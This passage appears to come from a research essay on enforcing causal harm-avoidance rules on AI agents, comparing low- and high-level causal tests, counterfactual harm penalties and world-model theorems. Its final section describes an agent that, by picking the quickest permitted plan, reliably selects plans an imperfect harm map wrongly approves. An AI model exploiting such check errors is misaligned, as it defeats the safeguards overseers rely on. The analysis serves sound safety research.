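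Many facts that matter for actual causes don't leave enough traces. A broken bottle is visible from any angle long afterwards, but whose rock arrived first may show in only a few frames from one camera. That fact decides whether Suzy or Billy broke the bottle, yet the theorem gives no reason to expect a robot's model to contain it. Natural latents may therefore be better for identifying effects than for identifying the witnesses needed to find their causes.

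A shared variable can also have different causes in the two models. Suppose that a dial on the wall and a thermometer across the room always show the room's temperature. The two readings are independent given the temperature, and either one is enough to determine it. This holds whether the dial controls the heating or only displays the temperature. Turning the dial up would warm the room and raise the thermometer reading only if the dial controls the heating. Two models could therefore agree on every observation and share the concept of temperature, yet disagree about whether the dial's setting caused the room to be warm. Someone would have to turn the dial to find out which model is right.

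## Enforcing a causal requirement on an agent that uses other variables

Suppose an agent has to obey the rule "your action must not be an actual cause of E", where E is an everyday event such as the vase breaking. Definitions of actual cause apply to what has already happened, but the agent must apply the rule before it acts. For each available action and each context it considers possible, it can predict what would happen and check whether the action would be a cause of E. Someone also has to set a limit on how probable a violation may be. The agent can run the test in its own low-level model or in the person's high-level one.

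### Two places to run the test

The low-level test needs only the part of the state map τ that determines which low-level states count as E. It also needs a low-level variable for the action and a list of alternatives. For each context, the agent takes these steps:

1. Set the action and run the model. If the result isn't an E state, the action passes.
2. Otherwise, switch to each alternative action while holding different sets of other variables at their values from the first run.
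3. If any combination leads to a state that isn't an E state, the action would be a cause of E.

In step 2, the variables the agent holds fixed may mean nothing to the person, and there may be far too many sets of variables to try. The rule also becomes stricter as the model becomes more detailed, because conservatively adding variables can turn a single event into a cause but can't stop it from being one. A robot with a better model may therefore have to avoid actions that the same rule used to allow. In a model of particles, if we describe effects in as much detail as the model does, nearly every action is a cause of nearly everything later, as with the distant planet and stagflation.

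*Owner-Harm* (2026), which concerns agents that damage whoever deploys them, defines harm in a way that has this problem. Under its definition, a sequence of actions is harmful if the owner's utility falls and at least one action is a "proximate or distal cause" of the change from the initial state to the final one. If a state includes every detail, almost any action helps cause that change. An agent that saves a file while a flood ruins the owner's office would meet both conditions.

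The high-level test also needs the rest of τ, equations that relate the person's concepts, and a match between the agent's actions and high-level actions. The agent translates the context and the action, then searches for a witness in the small model. This search is quick, but it covers only alternatives and witnesses the person's concepts can express. It misses causes such as the choice of road in the parcel example, and it gives a light touch and a hard knock the same verdict if both count as "bump". An error in τ or in the high-level equations can also change the answer.

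### Who gets hurt

A self-driving car's brakes fail on a narrow road, with one pedestrian ahead on each side. The car can steer left (C = 1) or right (C = 0), and will hit the pedestrian on that side. L is 1 if the left pedestrian is hurt and R is 1 if the right one is, so L = C and R = 1 − C. Someone is hurt when L + R ≥ 1. These are the equations from the parcel example with the variables renamed.

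| Effect and model | Is steering left a cause? | Is steering right a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone is hurt", with L and R | Yes, holding R at 0 | Yes, holding L at 0 |
| "Someone is hurt", with only the number hurt | No | No |
| "The left pedestrian is hurt", with L and R | Yes | No, since it doesn't happen |

The low-level test forbids both options, so it doesn't help the car choose. The high-level test allows both because one person is hurt either way, but the choice determines who is hurt. If the car steers left, the left pedestrian can truthfully say that steering right would have spared them. The high-level model has no event that corresponds to this complaint because it includes only the total number of people hurt.

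The total can also hide other differences. If two people are standing on the right, steering left hurts one person and steering right hurts two. Someone is hurt either way, so neither choice causes "someone is hurt". We would need a separate rule against causing two injuries.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses totals in this way in a worked safety case. It defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any deaths, or more than one casualty. This definition may be suitable for judging a whole product, but a causal test in those variables could not distinguish the two pedestrians.

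Neither level gives the right verdict by default. Many people would accept the high-level verdict for the parcel, where only the delivery matters, but reject it for the pedestrians, even though the equations are the same. Naming each pedestrian in the rules makes it possible to state the complaint, but the car then breaks one rule or the other whatever it does.

### Objectives that penalise harm

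We can penalize causes of harm instead of forbidding them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80 percent and kills the rest. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover, but only the second kills people who would have lived without treatment, and they make up 10 percent of all patients.

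To measure this difference, they compare the outcome of an action a with what would have happened to the same person under a default action ā:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

Here U is the person's utility. The agent then maximises expected utility minus λ times the harm, so it accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as great. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the same model, giving up 2 percent of the maximum effect can reduce the expected harm by 90 percent.

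Richens and colleagues prove that an objective based only on actions, contexts and outcomes can't reliably replace this penalty. If the possible utilities of at least three actions overlap, some change in the environment makes any such objective favour needless harm, even after retraining. The proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm, like the two staircase lamps.

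The method requires a utility function, a default action, and a structural causal model of the action, context and outcome. If the model is unknown, the paper suggests using an upper bound on the harm. This bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so it can't show that the first is harmless.

If the car's default is to steer right and utility is the number of people unhurt, steering left does no harm by this definition. The paper also lets us count only the effects along selected causal paths. If we count just the path through the left pedestrian, steering left does harm. We now have to choose paths instead of a level of abstraction, and the paper leaves that choice to the practitioner.

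Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition instead. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person's utility is below a default level.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, that alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome.

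In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, mildly injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the swerve harmed Bob, because we can hold fixed that he did not hit the stationary car. But it was not strict harm, since doing nothing would have led to a worse crash. If the modeller adds the option of alerting Bob, and he would then have avoided both collisions, the harm becomes strict. The verdict depends on which values the modeller gives the action variable, and Beckers and colleagues don't expect there to be a single correct model.

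They also discuss a forced choice between two children, only one of whom can live. Saving the first child strictly harms the person affected, because if we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch the choice, both live. Saving the second child does too, by symmetry. The low-level test gives the same result for the pedestrians.

However, they elsewhere require the modeller to combine all parts of the outcome into a single variable, so that nobody can intervene on them separately. If we combine the children's survival into one variable, we can no longer run the test. Switching the choice then gives an equally bad outcome, and neither choice does any harm.

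Richens and colleagues object to letting the definition use any witness. They imagine an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier would die either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved him. The officer's decision therefore counts as harmful, which they think is wrong.

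Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also focus on individuals and apply a similar penalty to sequences of decisions. Their harm rate is the probability that an action gives someone a worse outcome than a reference action would have. Estimating it requires the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions, which can't be measured because nobody receives both. For example, suppose both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is better by 1 on average. By their formula, the harm rate is 24 percent if the correlation is 0 and about 1 percent if it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

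Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much harm an agent expects its decisions to cause according to its own model. They show that an observer can at best bound this expected harm. Their printed bounds don't seem to fit their definition, because the bounds imply that harm is certain when both decisions always succeed. Bounds that fit the definition put the expected harm of each treatment between 0 and 0.2, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it expects to kill anyone.

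| Proposal | Variables taken as given | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Action, context and outcome | Default action |
| Beckers and colleagues | The modeller's causal variables, including one for the outcome | Alternative actions and a default utility |
| Li and colleagues | State, action and a numerical outcome | Reference action |
| Bellot and colleagues | Variables that the agent's model shares with the observer's | Baseline decision |

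All four start from variables that already have a meaning for people, so none of them has to construct τ. Bellot and colleagues come closest to the problem. They consider a medical AI that pursues its own concept of disease progression instead of the intended biomarker. If the AI's concept indicates health in at least 90 percent of the cases where the biomarker does, an observer can still place weak limits on what the AI's preferences could be. The observer can't place any limits if the relation between the two is unknown.

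### What capable agents must know

Perhaps any sufficiently capable agent has to learn the right causal model anyway. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind for agents that make good decisions after a wide range of known changes to their environment, including setting any variable to a fixed value and choosing between such changes at random. For almost all decision problems of the type they consider, such an agent's policy determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal.

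The proof uses the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches. In a simplified example, one change makes decision 1 better by 1 unit, and another makes decision 2 better by an unknown amount g. If the agent switches to decision 2 when the second change has a probability of 0.25, then 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × g, so g is 3. Many such switching points together determine the model's probabilities and which variables affect which.

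The theorist chooses the variables before the proof begins. If one of them is "the vase is broken", the policy contains enough information to work out what affects whether the vase breaks. But the agent's own predictions need not use that variable.

The theorem also has two limits that matter for a rule about causes. First, it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a program classifies images, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to other cases. Second, the resulting model covers interventions but not counterfactuals, so it doesn't distinguish the two staircase lamps if the upstairs switch is not among the variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that such models can support formal definitions of harm, but *Counterfactual harm* shows that the same outcome statistics are compatible with different amounts of harm.

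Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do affect their environment. The agent pursues goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices between pairs of goals reveal which goal is more likely to succeed. From these choices, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

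√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error for P = 0.5 is at most 0.1. For P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, six times P. Such an agent might therefore have almost no information about a rare accident, the kind of event the rule may be meant to prevent.

This theorem treats each complete state as a unit, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of variables over another. In the example with Ann, Ben and the hats, the probabilities of moving between states are the same whether we describe each state by seat or by person. Richens and colleagues say they recover the environment's dynamics, not the agent's subjective model. They also show that an optimal agent need not know which of two variables affects the other if both change in the same time step. Their proof assumes that the agent observes the whole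 state, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to relax.

An agent's tasks may determine which variables it uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that models can represent the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions. Some agents may use concepts close to ours. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) develops a language model that simulates the environments other language agents work in. If a model predicts "the vase is broken" in words, the effect is much easier to identify. But we would still need to know what the model predicts when we change the action and hold a witness fixed.

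### Comparing the repairs

We could keep the low-level test but admit only witnesses with a high-level counterpart. Under a constructive abstraction, this means holding whole blocks of variables at their actual values. If the action has its own variable in both models, the two tests then always agree, and adding detail within a block no longer makes the rule stricter. But the low-level test now gives the high-level verdict even when that verdict is wrong, so both ways of steering become permissible in the model that counts injuries.

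A more cautious policy is to forbid any action that either test rules out. This catches causes that one test misses, but it also produces the false alarms of both, such as the one from the impossible pair of pixel counts. In the pedestrian example, it leaves the car with no permitted option. Doing nothing may also be forbidden, because an omission can be a cause. The policy suits a robot that can usually wait or choose another route, but other agents need a rule for choosing among forbidden actions. They could choose the one with the least counterfactual harm, but someone would have to specify the default action to compare against.

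Another option is to restrict the agent to behaviour that carries out a named high-level action, such as "drive" or "rescue". Every log of its behaviour then has a high-level description, as the theorems on actions and programs require. The designers must also ensure that all ways of carrying out an action have the same high-level effects, which may mean separating "touch the shelf gently" from "knock the shelf". The agent loses any useful behaviour that nobody named. This restriction also doesn't settle how to describe the effect, so naming the actions "steer left" and "steer right" doesn't help with the car.

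*AUDITA* (2026) uses a similar restriction to investigate failures in multi-agent systems. It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to certified messages between agents and to required interventions that nobody issued. People can therefore understand every candidate cause, including a failure to send a "halt" message. The system re-runs the agents to check its findings before reporting them, which is easier after a failure in a recorded system than before a robot acts in a kitchen.

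When the map is unreliable, the agent can refer the decision to a person. It could do so when the two tests give different results, or when the predicted outcome is within the map's known error of the threshold. Both signs can miss cases, because the two tests may rest on the same mistake about what counts as E. In the example with the tampered camera, a person who sees only the agent's translation would make that mistake too.

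Referral also takes time. In the example with Bob, the built-in standard gives a driver 10 seconds to react, but the car will crash in 8. People have to decide in advance what the car should do in such emergencies. Referral is more practical for slow decisions such as medical treatment, where someone can also examine the evidence without relying on the agent's map.

### Optimising against an imperfect map

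A map that is right about most plans may be wrong about the plan an agent chooses. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 plans for clearing a shelf. The 500 quick plans would cause the vase to break, and the 500 slow ones would not. The map classifies every slow plan correctly but misses 1 percent of the violations, so it classifies five quick plans as acceptable. It is right about 99.5 percent of the plans.

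If the robot picked a permitted plan at random, it would break the rule about 1 percent of the time. But if it picks the quickest permitted plan, it always chooses one of the five that the map wrongly permits, because breaking the rule saves time. The robot doesn't need to know that the map is wrong or intend to exploit it for this to happen.

A wider search makes this more likely. If the map's errors are independent, the chance that it clears at least one violation is about 10 percent with 10 quick plans and over 99 percent with 500. A more capable agent that can think of more plans therefore needs a more accurate map. Errors in the other direction do less damage because they only rule out permissible plans.

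This is a form of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Richens and colleagues use the term for the extreme harm that can result from maximising a drug's benefit while ignoring its harms. They also warn that agents with a harm penalty remain vulnerable to errors in their causal model. Even with the penalty, a plan looks better to the agent if the model underestimates its harm.

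We should therefore measure a map's accuracy on the plans the agent selects, not on a random sample. It also helps to keep the map out of the search. If the robot chooses the quickest plan without consulting the map, and we then check only that plan, a violation gets through 1 percent of the time. After a failed check, the robot should stop or ask a person, because letting it propose new plans until one passes would recreate the original search.
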